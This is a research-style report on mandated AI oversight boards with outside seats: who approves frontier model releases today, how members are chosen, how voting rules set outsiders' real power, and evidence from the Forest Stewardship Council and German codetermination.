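# Mandated oversight boards with outside seats and their power over AI developers

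## What is a mandated oversight board, and who decides at AI companies today?

A mandated oversight board is a body that oversees a company, has seats for people from outside it, and draws its authority from a source the company cannot cancel alone, such as a statute, a legal settlement or a trust deed. An outside seat is one reserved by rule for someone who neither works for the company nor speaks for its management or its ordinary investors. Outside seats have long been used in medical research but are new and rare in artificial intelligence. Interest in them has grown because a few companies now decide whether to train more capable models and whether to let other people use them, and those decisions affect people far beyond the companies' own customers.

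### Boards, duties and committees

Shareholders normally elect a company's board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and is legally responsible for the company. Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty, which in an ordinary American company mean acting in the shareholders' interests. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. Their directors must balance that purpose against returns to shareholders, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over how they do so.

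According to *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law in Canada and New Zealand allows boards to take full account of employees and other affected groups but does not require boards to consider them. How much weight these groups get therefore depends largely on who the directors are.

In Germany, a management board runs the company, and a supervisory board appoints the managers, monitors them and can dismiss them. In large companies, employees' representatives hold up to half of the supervisory board's seats. A research ethics committee is a panel, usually of scientists and lay people, that must approve a study on human beings before it begins.

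An AI developer's release decisions settle "whether, how, and under what conditions" a system becomes available (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). Its resource decisions settle how much money, staff and computing power goes to which work, including whether to train a new model at all. The line between the two is blurry. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies use their most advanced systems internally first and may never release some of them. A board that reviewed only public launches could miss the riskiest use, so the paper proposes a separate board for internal use. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, and that the earlier ones can make it inevitable.

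### Four grades of outside power

Outsiders can have one of four levels of power over these decisions. The weakest is a right to information, where the company tells them what it plans to do or has done. In an advisory role, they can make recommendations, which management may reject. Only the other two powers bind the company. A veto lets outsiders block a decision management has made, and under joint decision, management cannot act until the outsiders agree.

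A veto and a joint decision lead to different results when the board does nothing. If the board meets late, splits, or never hears of the problem, the release goes ahead under a veto but is held up under joint decision. This default can matter as much as the number of seats.

Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that at most AI laboratories, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They also regard a stop power that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". Their example is the Swiss financial regulator, which had concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

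### Mandated, independent, representative

People often confuse mandate, independence and representation. Mandate concerns where a board's authority comes from, independence concerns its members' ties to the company, and representation concerns whom they speak for. German employee representatives have a mandate and speak for a group, but most of them draw a salary from the company they oversee. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and represent no constituency.

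xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows why the mandate matters. It became a benefit corporation in 2023 and dropped the status in May 2024 by quietly amending its charter. It went on describing itself to a court as a benefit corporation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's twice-yearly grading of AI companies. What a company gives itself, it can usually take back. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* raises the same objection to voluntary government vetting of models: the laboratories can walk away at any time.

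Rosenbacke and colleagues judge an overseer's independence by asking who can fire the overseer and who pays the pension. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up to coordinate testing and incident reports, does poorly on this test because the companies fund it. It also has no mandate. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, compared it with FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA works because a government agency supervises it, but no such agency supervises the new body.

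### Who approves a release now

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. In December 2025, the researchers scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised one at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention the matter, and 100% is the highest possible standard. One researcher first scored governance, another first scored everything else, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

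The researchers counted three companies with risk oversight at board level. Only two, OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver, have a designated board committee for it, and each scored 90%. Anthropic's board received reports and approved changes to the policy but had no such committee, and the company scored 25%. The other nine scored 10% or less. Only Anthropic described a clear oversight body outside the board, its trust, and it scored 75% for this. Ten of the twelve companies scored zero for oversight outside the board.

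These figures are generous as a measure of outside power. A company could meet the criterion for a board committee even if no outsiders sat on it. Anthropic's 75% was for a trust that received reports and advised on policy changes.

Stelling and colleagues judge that in most cases chief executives keep substantial discretion over whether a model goes ahead, without enough challenge from the board, though they don't quantify that discretion. The procedures are fairly clear, and ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they make go/no-go decisions. Most procedures leave the final decision to senior management. OpenAI's framework left all final decisions to its "Leadership", including whether to accept remaining risk, and Anthropic's left them to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy.

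The assessment covers documents only. A company with careful habits and thin paperwork would score badly, and one that ignored its own fine promises would score well. Anthropic's scores also rest on a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute collected newer evidence, up to 3 June 2026, on nine companies:

| Company | Who approves a release | Oversight above that |
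|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | Board and trust receive the decision; both must approve if a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, on advice from an internal safety group | Board committee that may reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | An unspecified "appropriate governance function" | Framework names no board-level risk committee |
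| Meta | Chief AI Officer | Board of directors, with no stated power over releases |
| xAI | Framework does not specify | Framework names no oversight body |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai | No published framework | No published framework |

Every framework that names the person who approves a release names an executive. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows this. Its signatories promise to assign oversight of the most serious risks to a board committee or to a suitable independent body, so a committee of the company's own directors meets the requirement.

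Recent US government actions show that an outsider can stop the release of an AI model, not just advise on it. On 12 June 2026 the government issued an export-control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. Third Way notes that the order was not based on a systematic evaluation; another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the think tank Center for American Progress recounts that the administration cleared a broad release in July. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) found no clear answer on who should decide to stop a release or what evidence should trigger that decision. A standing board's rules would have to settle both questions in advance.

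### The case for outside seats

Discussions of who decides usually start with commercial pressure. An executive who holds back a model gives up revenue and perhaps the company's place among the leading developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approach danger lines, and that some of them made the pledge depend on what competitors do.

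*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes shielding overseers from this pressure the way American law has shielded the Federal Reserve, whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, are hard to dismiss and do not depend on Congress for money. It recommends similar protection for safety teams inside the company, because a board that relies on the chief executive's appointees will hear what they choose to pass on.

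Another argument concerns people whom a model can harm although they are neither customers nor shareholders. They have no vote in the company, and developers seldom consult them. In the survey behind *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 28% of participants acknowledged that their AI system affects the general public, while 4% had involved the public in developing it. Outsiders who did take part mostly tested prototypes or usability and had little chance to change the system substantially. The survey covered the wider AI field rather than frontier developers specifically.

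Another concern is legitimacy. Austin argues that nobody elected the executives who decide how much risk the public should bear, and that the public seems to want more caution than it is getting. Austin cites polls in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards can be put in place, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if progress slowed. However, someone can want a pause and safety standards and still doubt that a seat on a company's board is the way to get them.

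### The case against

Outside seats slow companies down, and Caputo concedes that overseers who can resist management add friction and use resources that could have gone into useful products. Caputo also concedes that American courts have been turning against independent agencies for much the same reasons.

Expertise is a harder problem. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), which deals with developers and their business customers, grants that a developer may see a jump in capability or signs of misuse that no customer could reliably observe in time, and that the developer should therefore keep strong authority over releases. Outside board members would often be in the customers' position. This is a good reason to let a developer's own experts stop a model, but a weaker reason to let them approve one alone, since the people who see the danger first also work under the most pressure to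 discount it. Still, a badly informed outsider can do damage by blocking a safe model or by approving a dangerous one on management's word. In the second case, the outsider has formal authority, meaning the right to decide, but real authority stays with whoever prepared the briefing.

The last objection is that shared decisions make it unclear who is responsible. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person behind every important decision because responsibility can get lost in a committee, and on a board with two equal sides, each could blame the other. But they would also give an outsider whom the company cannot dismiss the power to stop a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. Their objection therefore counts more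 against joint decisions than against a veto, which leaves an executive responsible for approving an action and the outsider responsible for blocking it.

Suppose outsiders held half the seats on such a board. An outside minority can always be outvoted, and an outside majority would come close to taking over the company. Equal representation, or parity, lies between the two, and one American bill would introduce it. Could such a board, with a mandate the company cannot change, bind an AI developer's decisions on releasing models and on spending money and computing power? No frontier developer has yet had a board that combines a legal mandate, equal outside representation and power over releases. The evidence has to come from partial cases in and around AI, including China's review committees and Meta's Oversight Board for social media content, and from older institutions such as German supervisory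 boards and research ethics committees.

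## Who gets the outside seats, and who chooses them?

Giving outsiders half the seats on a board does little to constrain a company that can fill those seats with its friends. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) review the options for appointing, paying and removing members and say which they prefer. They wrote for companies that set up a board voluntarily, so some of their advice needs adjusting for a mandated one.

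### Which groups should have seats?

The main candidates for the outside seats are workers, users, scientists, government officials and the communities that a model affects. Workers know the company from the inside, but they depend on it for their pay and, at AI companies, often own shares in it. Users notice faults that engineers miss, though they may want the next model released soon. Officials answer to elected politicians, but governments buy AI and want their own country's companies to beat foreign competitors.

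Scientists can judge technical evidence, but they often need a developer's permission to study its frontier models, so even a professor with no financial tie to the company may need its goodwill. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, expect laboratories to favour outside researchers who they think will support their market interests.

The case for giving seats to affected communities rests mainly on democratic legitimacy. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to AI*, want these communities to help set a system's objectives and decide which risks are acceptable. They admit that fair representation across very different communities is hard to define. It is even harder to define for a frontier model, because the model affects nearly everyone.

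They also warn that participation can be token. They use the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of participation, which has eight rungs, from manipulation of citizens at the bottom to citizen control at the top. On the middle rungs, which include informing and consulting people, the public takes part but someone else decides. An outside seat on a board that management can ignore also belongs on these rungs.

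Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise, and they want members to be diverse and to represent historically marginalised communities. But they don't reserve seats for any group, and they leave it to whoever appoints the board to weigh these qualities.

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* offers some evidence on whom companies involve when they are free to choose. It compared 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and the UN, with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to shift decision-making power towards affected people. Only 11% of the practitioners gave this as one of their reasons, while 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs, usually to make a product that would sell.

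Most practitioners (58%) had involved typical end users. Although 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% had involved such people. Practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. Developers, senior executives and the legal team most often decided whom to involve. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives with users or affected people, and one described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

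The sample was mostly male and British, and 99 of the 130 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The recruitment notice mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who favour it. If so, the true gap between guidance and practice is wider than the study found. The study covered consultation during development, not board seats, but it suggests that affected non-users will rarely get a seat unless a rule reserves one for them.

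### How many members, for how long, and who pays?

Most of the boards that Schuett and colleagues looked at have between 10 and 20 members. Google's short-lived council had eight, the police-equipment company Axon's ethics board had 11, Microsoft's internal committee had 20 and Meta's Oversight Board had 22. Larger boards can handle more cases and include more points of view, while smaller ones agree more easily but are more affected by a single member's conflict of interest. As a rule of thumb, Schuett and colleagues suggest that the number of members should grow with the workload.

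On a board of twelve, parity would give outsiders six seats, only one more than they need to seat one person from each of the five groups. Parity also makes conflicts of interest harder to handle. Schuett and colleagues say that members with a conflict must abstain, but if one outsider abstains, the company's side has a majority. A parity board would need substitutes who can vote in that member's place.

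Schuett and colleagues argue that removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and that nobody should lose a seat over a decision on the substance of a case. They don't recommend a length of term. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice, which gives them a reason to please whoever decides on renewal. A single long term, closer to the 14 years of a Federal Reserve governor, would remove that reason, but a specialist's knowledge of AI could be badly out of date by the end of it.

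Pay depends on how much work the board does. Axon paid members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, with two official meetings a year. Members of Meta's board work part-time and reportedly earn six-figure salaries. None of the external boards in the paper seems to require full-time work. Schuett and colleagues think that full-time members would understand a company better, but that few qualified people would be free to do the job.

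If a company funds its board directly, it can use the money as leverage. Schuett and colleagues therefore prefer an indirect route, such as Meta's, which pays several years' money in advance into a trust that funds its board, whose budget is about $20 million a year. They consider state funding implausible, which is reasonable for a voluntary board. But a law that created a board could also impose a fixed levy on developers to pay for it, so that management and the board wouldn't have to negotiate over the next year's budget.

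### Five ways of choosing

Whoever picks the members has a good deal of influence over the board's later decisions. Capture happens when someone with a stake in those decisions gains control over who makes them, and each selection method allows it in a different way.

| Who chooses | Example | Who could capture the choice |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Google's 2019 council | Management, by picking friendly or famous people |
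| Sitting members | Later members of Meta's Oversight Board | The first members, and whoever picked them |
| Government | Nomination by state governors, as some researchers propose | The party in power, and companies that lobby it |
| Election within a group | Worker representatives in Germany | The best-organised faction in the group |
| Lottery | Citizens' assemblies | Whoever sets the question, briefs the members or draws up a list of candidates |

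Letting the company choose the members can go badly, as it did at Google. In 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times a year and publish summaries of its discussions. Two of its eight members were controversial, and Google employees petitioned to remove them. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google shut the council down one week after announcing it.

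Schuett and colleagues conclude that the first appointments can determine whether a board survives, and that a formation committee with enough time and expertise should usually make them. Meta used such a committee for its Oversight Board. A committee would help with vetting, but the company would still choose who sits on it. A mandate would have prevented Google from closing the council but not from choosing its members badly, and a board that Google could neither close nor repair might have been worse.

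Schuett and colleagues prefer that the board make later appointments itself, because a company that fills each vacancy can gradually change the board's direction. This protects independence better than representation, because sitting members would decide who speaks for workers or the public, and those groups could not replace someone who stopped speaking for them.

Government selection gives the public an indirect say, and it is the most natural method for a board created by law. However, an administration that wants a national champion could appoint people who will approve everything, and one with a grudge against a developer could appoint people who will reject everything. Dividing the appointments among several governments or parties would make either kind of stacking harder.

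Elections let members of a group remove a representative who serves them badly. They work best when it is clear who belongs to the group, as with a company's employees, but there is no register of people affected by AI. If anyone who cared enough could vote, the result would favour organisations with the money to mobilise supporters, including industry groups.

A lottery avoids this because nobody can campaign to be drawn. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) argue that volunteers have only a weak claim to speak for the public, since they select themselves, and that a group chosen by stratified sampling has a stronger one. Stratified sampling means drawing people at random within categories such as age or region so that the group resembles the population.

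### Boards chosen by the public

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues propose oversight boards whose members, in the simplest version, are ordinary people drawn by lot. They think another version might be more palatable, in which state governors or other members of government nominate candidates and a body drawn by lot votes on which of them join the board. The people drawn by lot would then not have to judge models themselves. Two or three board members might also commit to voting as a public poll or a citizens' assembly decides.

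They also suggest a golden share, a nominal share that can outvote all the others. A trust would hold it, and a committee drawn by lot or elected by stakeholders would run the trust. The committee would have broader power than a release board, since it could outvote the other shareholders on any matter put to a shareholder vote.

The proposal takes up only a few sentences in a long paper about whether to publish models openly. It leaves open how large the board would be, what it could decide and how quickly a citizens' assembly could instruct its delegates before a release. It also suggests something laboratories could do voluntarily, so the mandate would have to come from elsewhere. In the version with nominations, capture would most likely happen at the nomination stage, because a body drawn by lottery can't choose a critic whom nobody has nominated.

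Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, provide a way to grade such arrangements. Their Democracy Levels framework, which they modelled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars, runs from L0 to L5:

- **L0:** The company decides alone.
- **L1:** A democratic process informs the company, which decides what to do with the result.
- **L2:** The process produces a finished decision that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance.
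- **L3:** The decision binds the company, as long as it is feasible and within the agreed remit.
- **L4:** Binding processes start automatically when a set condition is met, such as a plan to deploy a new model.
- **L5:** Democratic bodies also control when and how such processes take place.

A release board would need to be at L3 or above to have binding power. At L3 the company could still choose which releases to send to the board, so L4 is the more useful target.

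The level measures only how much power the company has handed over. The framework also has 13 tests of whether the process should have that power, including whether the final decision-makers represent the population and are well informed, whether the process can withstand manipulation, and whether the company can legally bind itself. Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving binding power to a process that fails such tests can lock in a bad decision.

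The framework places the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts at L4 but notes that Meta did not design the board to be democratically representative. Anthropic once asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI system. That exercise reached only L1 because Anthropic had not committed in advance to accepting the results. Neither case combined power with representation, and the framework does not settle whether a board with both would make better decisions about releases.

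### Equal chambers at the Forest Stewardship Council

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, runs a label for wood and paper from responsibly managed forests. It is one of the few organisations that have given stakeholders equal representation for decades. Unlike an AI board, it has no legal mandate, and its members set the rules for a voluntary label rather than run the companies that use it.

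According to FSC's *Governance*, its more than 1,000 members belong to an economic, a social or an environmental chamber, and each chamber has a third of the vote. Each chamber splits its vote equally between members from the global North and South. Within each half, organisations have 90% of the vote and individuals 10%, as FSC explains, so a rush of new individual members could not take over a chamber.

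Under FSC's rules, a motion at the general assembly needs a simple majority in every chamber and two thirds of the vote overall, and more than half of each chamber's voting power must be present. Requiring a majority in every chamber lets industry block any change with only a third of the votes, and the other two chambers can each do the same.

Votes at FSC's October 2022 assembly in Bali show how this works. The figures come from Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*. Earthsight is a campaign group and hardly neutral, since it organised a 2021 open letter to FSC's board demanding structural reform.

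A motion for mandatory tracing of certified wood won 74% of the total vote and 90% in the environmental chamber. It failed because the economic chamber voted against it by 54% to 46%. Another motion would have required companies that advertise an FSC certificate to handle at least some certified wood. It won 69% overall but failed because 74% of the economic chamber opposed it. Earthsight counts a third veto, against a motion to change the culture at FSC's headquarters, but that motion won only 52% and would have missed the two-thirds threshold anyway.

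The social and environmental chambers used the same power to reject a motion that 73% of the economic chamber supported. According to Earthsight, it would have let FSC expel members for denigrating it. FSC's *Motions Outcome* lists all four motions among those that failed. The expulsion motion is a useful warning about removal rules, because it put at risk the organisations that criticised FSC most.

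The chambers also don't always vote as blocs. Pulp and paper companies had wanted for years to certify plantations that had replaced natural forest after 1994. In Bali, large majorities in all three chambers, including 90% in the environmental one, voted to move the cut-off date to 2020. Supporters hoped that bringing the companies back in would force them to compensate communities they had harmed.

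So the chambers are balanced in that none can impose its will on the others. But equal vetoes favour whoever is content with the existing rules, and in 2022 that was often industry. On an AI board, the rule that applies when members can't agree would determine whether deadlock helped the cautious side or the company.

Equal votes also don't guarantee equal control of the agenda. Under FSC's protocol (2019), all motions go first to a committee appointed by the board of directors. For the 2025 assembly, FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) proposed barring new motions during the week of the meeting, except a motion to create a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples.

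FSC (2025) reports that members voted on 36 motions and passed 16. Neither that motion nor a proposal to adjust the voting weights of individuals and organisations, listed in FSC's *Motions Outcomes*, is among those passed. A fourth chamber with equal weight would have reduced each existing chamber's share from a third to a quarter, and every existing chamber would have had to agree. This is a good reason to plan the first allocation of seats on an AI board carefully, or to let someone other than the current members change it.

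Members passed criteria for assigning newcomers to chambers, which are needed because giving the chambers equal weight does little to balance power if an industry ally can join the social chamber. They also approved a roadmap for a digital system to track volumes of certified wood, three years after the economic chamber vetoed mandatory tracing. The veto seems to have delayed the idea and perhaps weakened it.

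Earthsight also reports that many of the environmental groups that helped found FSC have left, so fewer critics now use the environmental chamber's votes. It objects, too, that logging companies pay the private auditors who certify them, a conflict of interest that equal votes did not remove. Members passed a motion in 2017 to look into such threats to the label's integrity, but FSC ended a discussion of the problem in 2021 without resolving it.

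### Does representation cost expertise?

One objection to giving seats to ordinary people is that they can't judge a frontier model. This is often true of an individual member. Someone drawn by lot is unlikely to know whether a test for dangerous capabilities was well designed, and Schuett and colleagues note that people with the relevant expertise are scarce.

The objection applies less clearly to a whole board, because members can consult specialists, as citizens' assemblies routinely do. Schuett and colleagues suggest hiring outside firms and inviting a company's safety engineers to explain test results, and Microsoft's committee regularly brings engineers into its working groups. But the advice will be independent only if the board has its own budget and the right to choose its advisers.

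The decision also requires more than one kind of knowledge. Technical experts can assess whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, but their expertise doesn't settle how much of that risk the public should accept. People who live with a system's effects may also see dangers that its developers miss. In the stakeholder study, 22 of the 29 organisations recommended involvement partly because it helps to anticipate risks. One practitioner had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management cared only about the damage to the company's reputation. That company had the knowledge it needed but lacked someone with the power to insist that it act.

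Ovadya and colleagues score representation separately from being well informed, so a board can do well on both or fail both. In the version of the Seger proposal with nominations, a representative group chooses among qualified candidates, which is meant to achieve both. A mandated board could also divide its outside seats between independent specialists and people chosen by workers or the public.

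The trade-off is hardest to avoid when seats and time are short. On a board with six outside seats, every representative takes a place that a specialist could have had, and lay members of a board that meets twice a year have little chance to learn. No study seems to have put the same release decision to boards of experts, boards of representatives and mixed boards, so nobody knows how much including the public would weaken a board's judgement.

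## Do equal seats give equal power?

Outsiders who hold half the seats on a board have half the votes. This can give them a firm veto or very little power, depending on how many votes a decision needs and what happens when neither side has enough.

### Counting the votes

Suppose a board has n seats, outsiders hold k of them, and a motion needs q votes to pass. If the outsiders vote together, they can pass a motion alone when k ≥ q. They can block one when n − k < q, because the other members then have too few votes to pass it.

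On a board of twelve, split evenly between outsiders and the company's side, where a motion needs seven votes, neither side can pass a motion alone, but each can block the other's. Whether the outsiders can stop a release depends on the default rule. If a release needs the board's approval, their six votes are enough to stop it. If a release goes ahead unless the board objects, they need a seventh vote.

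Even outsiders who can block an approval lose this advantage after a launch. If a serious danger appears two months later, they need a seventh vote to withdraw the model. Approvals that expire after a set time would avoid this problem, because the company would have to win a new vote to keep the model available.

Other voting rules change what the outsiders need:

| Voting rule | To stop a release that needs approval | To stop a release that goes ahead unless the board objects |
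|---|---|---|
| Seven votes out of twelve | Outsiders can do it alone | Outsiders need one vote from the company's side |
| The same, with a casting vote for the company's chair | Outsiders need one vote from the company's side | Outsiders need one vote from the company's side |
| Seven votes out of thirteen, with one neutral member | Outsiders need the neutral member | Outsiders need the neutral member |
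| Two thirds, or eight votes out of twelve | Any five outsiders can do it | Outsiders need two votes from the company's side |

The chair's casting vote turns a 6–6 tie into a 7–6 win for the company, as if its side had an extra seat. If an outsider held the chair, the outsiders would win every tie instead. A law meant to give both sides equal power would therefore have to cover who chooses the chair as well as the number of seats.

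Adding a neutral member makes the default rule matter much less, because one side always gets seven votes when everyone votes. But the outsiders lose the veto they had when releases needed approval, and the two sides argue instead over who picks the neutral member. A two-thirds rule makes the default matter more, because it is harder to overturn. This helps the outsiders if releases must wait for approval, and the company if releases can go ahead without it.

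All of this assumes the outsiders stay united. Suppose the company's side backs a release and each of the six outsiders has a 10% chance of joining it, independently of the others. If the company needs one outsider's vote, it has a 47% chance of getting it (1 − 0.9⁶). If it needs two, as under the two-thirds rule, the chance drops to 11%. Real board members talk to one another, so their votes aren't independent, but a veto that needs every outsider is clearly fragile.

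On a board with six company members and six outsiders, an absent or abstaining outsider gives the company a majority only if a release needs a majority of the votes cast. If a release needs seven votes regardless of attendance, the missing vote has the same effect as a no. Any law that requires equal seats, including Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for AI companies, has to specify the voting rule, because a company's lawyers will look for gaps in it.

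### Near-parity in German companies

Germany has two laws on equal seats, and they break ties differently. The Codetermination Act (*Gesetz über die Mitbestimmung der Arbeitnehmer*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 1976) applies to companies with more than 2,000 employees. Shareholders and workers each get six seats on the supervisory board, rising to eight each above 10,000 employees and ten each above 20,000. A company can choose a larger board than its size requires. *Aktien- und GmbH-Recht* (2026), a law course at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU), still lists the same board sizes.

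The workers' side of a twelve-seat board has four employees and two trade union representatives. Strictly, only the union representatives hold outside seats, because the other four work for the company. One of those four must be a senior manager, whom the other senior managers nominate. If that person votes with the shareholders, the shareholders' side has seven votes and doesn't need the casting vote.

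The procedure for choosing the chair determines who wins a tie. Under the 1976 Act, the board first tries to elect a chair and a deputy with the support of two thirds of its members, or eight votes out of twelve. If that fails, the shareholders' members choose the chair and the workers' members choose the deputy. Most motions then need a majority of the votes cast. After a tie, the board votes again on the same matter. If that vote also ties, the chair has two votes, but the deputy never gets a second vote.

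The workers can force another round and perhaps win a concession, but they can't stop a united shareholder side. Walking out wouldn't help either, because half the members make a quorum and the six shareholder members could take a valid vote alone.

The rules for appointing top managers follow the same pattern with more steps. The first vote needs two thirds of the members. If it fails, a committee of two members from each side has a month to suggest a candidate, and the board then votes by a majority of all its members. If nobody wins that vote, the chair gets two votes in the next one. Dismissals follow the same steps. The workers gain up to a month to negotiate, but the shareholders can still appoint whom they want at the end. A month's delay to an AI release might matter a good deal if outsiders could use it to commission more tests.

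The 1976 Act also exempts companies that directly and mainly serve scientific, educational, charitable or certain other purposes. An AI law with the same wording would give developers a reason to describe themselves as research organisations. A threshold based on the number of employees also fits AI poorly, since a developer with few employees can control a great deal of computing power.

Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the law in 1979, ruling it compatible with the basic rights of companies and shareholders, according to the legal publisher Haufe. The law leaves shareholders the final say, so the decision doesn't settle whether a law could take that away from them in every industry.

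### Full parity in coal and steel

The older law, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz über die Mitbestimmung der Arbeitnehmer in den Aufsichtsräten und Vorständen* (1951), gives nobody a casting vote. It covers coal, iron ore and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees. The standard board has eleven members, with five from each side and one neutral member who decides if the two sides disagree.

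One of each side's five members is not an ordinary representative. These two people and the neutral member can't work for the company, have a substantial economic interest in it, or hold a leadership post in a union or employers' association. They also can't have held such a post in the past year. The board therefore has three members who would come close to counting as independent under an AI law.

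Choosing the neutral member takes several steps because that person may decide every contested vote. The other ten members propose a candidate by majority, with at least three votes from each side. The shareholders' meeting, or another body with the power to elect board members, then votes on the proposal. If this process doesn't produce a neutral member, a mediation committee with two members from each side proposes three candidates. The electing body can reject all three only for serious reasons, which it must state, and a regional court can review the rejection. If the court upholds the rejection, the committee proposes three more people. The electing body can choose someone on its own only if the court upholds a second rejection or the committee makes no proposal.

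So the shareholders make the final choice here too, but only after giving reasons and persuading a court. That is a far weaker advantage than a casting vote the chair can use at any meeting. A law on AI boards could use the same procedure but give the final choice to the court, so that neither side would gain by refusing every candidate.

The 1951 Act also requires every company to have a labour director in its top management, whom the board can't appoint or dismiss if a majority of the workers' members vote against it. The 1976 Act requires a labour director but doesn't give the workers' members this veto. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a safety executive whom management couldn't appoint or remove without the outsiders' consent. Outsiders might find that more useful than a vote on every release, since they would have someone inside the company throughout the year.

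### What parity did to German companies

The statutes show who would win a contested vote, but most decisions by German supervisory boards are unanimous (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019, *Labor in the Boardroom*). Workers may be persuading the shareholders' side before the meeting, or they may be giving up on votes they expect to lose. Only in the first case would they have real authority without a formal majority.

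Jäger and his co-authors used a change in German law to study whether worker seats change anything. Until 1994, German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the supervisory board's seats, almost regardless of size. A last-minute political compromise abolished the rule for companies incorporated from 10 August 1994 but kept it for older ones. New companies still had to follow it if they grew past 500 employees, but fewer than 7% did. The researchers used social security records and company accounts to compare companies incorporated in the two years before the cut-off with those incorporated in the two years after. They also compared older and newer limited liability companies, whose rules hadn't changed, in case a company's age affected the results.

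Worker seats had no measurable effect on wages. After adjusting for the kinds of people the companies employed, the researchers estimated differences in pay of 0.4% to 2.3%, and their main comparisons ruled out an increase of more than about 4%. They found no effect on profits. Investment did not fall, although economists had warned that it would if workers could claim a share of the returns. Companies with worker seats had more than 50% more buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker, although that estimate is very imprecise.

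This design is strong because founders didn't know about the cut-off in time to plan around it. But it compares boards where workers hold a third of the seats with boards where they hold none. On a board of twelve, workers would have four votes and shareholders eight, so the study tests what happens when workers can speak and vote but shareholders can always outvote them.

*Capital, Labor, and The Firm* (Gorton and Schmid, 2004) found that companies with equal representation traded at a 31% stock market discount compared with companies with one-third representation. An earlier version, *Class Struggle inside the Firm* (Gorton and Schmid, 2000), put the discount at 26%, using 902 yearly observations of large listed non-financial companies from 1989 to 1993. It compared the companies' market value with the book value of their equity. Companies with equal representation also had more employees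 and higher wage bills for the same sales.

The discount is surprising if the shareholders' representatives stay united, because they then win every vote in both groups. But they may split. On a twelve-seat board, workers with a third of the seats need three shareholder members to reach seven votes, while workers with half the seats need only one. Gorton and Schmid cite a 1979 survey in which about a third of the shareholders' representatives owned no stock in the company. Many were suppliers, business partners or consultants, and some of these probably had more in common with management than with the owners. On a board with equal seats, one of them could give the workers a majority.

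Company size could also explain part of the discount. Equal representation applies to companies with more than 2,000 employees, so they differ in size from the comparison group. Gorton and Schmid first attributed as much of the difference in value to size as they could, and they still found the discount with three measures of size. But large companies may differ in ways that such adjustments miss, and these differences can be mistaken for an effect of worker representation. The economist Christine Blandhol and her co-authors found that workers earn more at companies with worker directors, but that the gap nearly disappears after accounting for size and union membership.

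Evidence on full parity is even thinner. Jäger and colleagues mention a 1981 study by the economist Jan Svejnar, who estimated that the 1951 coal and steel law raised wages in those industries by about 6%. Gorton and Schmid describe related work in which Svejnar found the increase in steel but not in coal mining. Bankruptcies and mergers have since left only a handful of companies under the law, too few to repeat the 1994 comparison for full parity, the form most relevant here.

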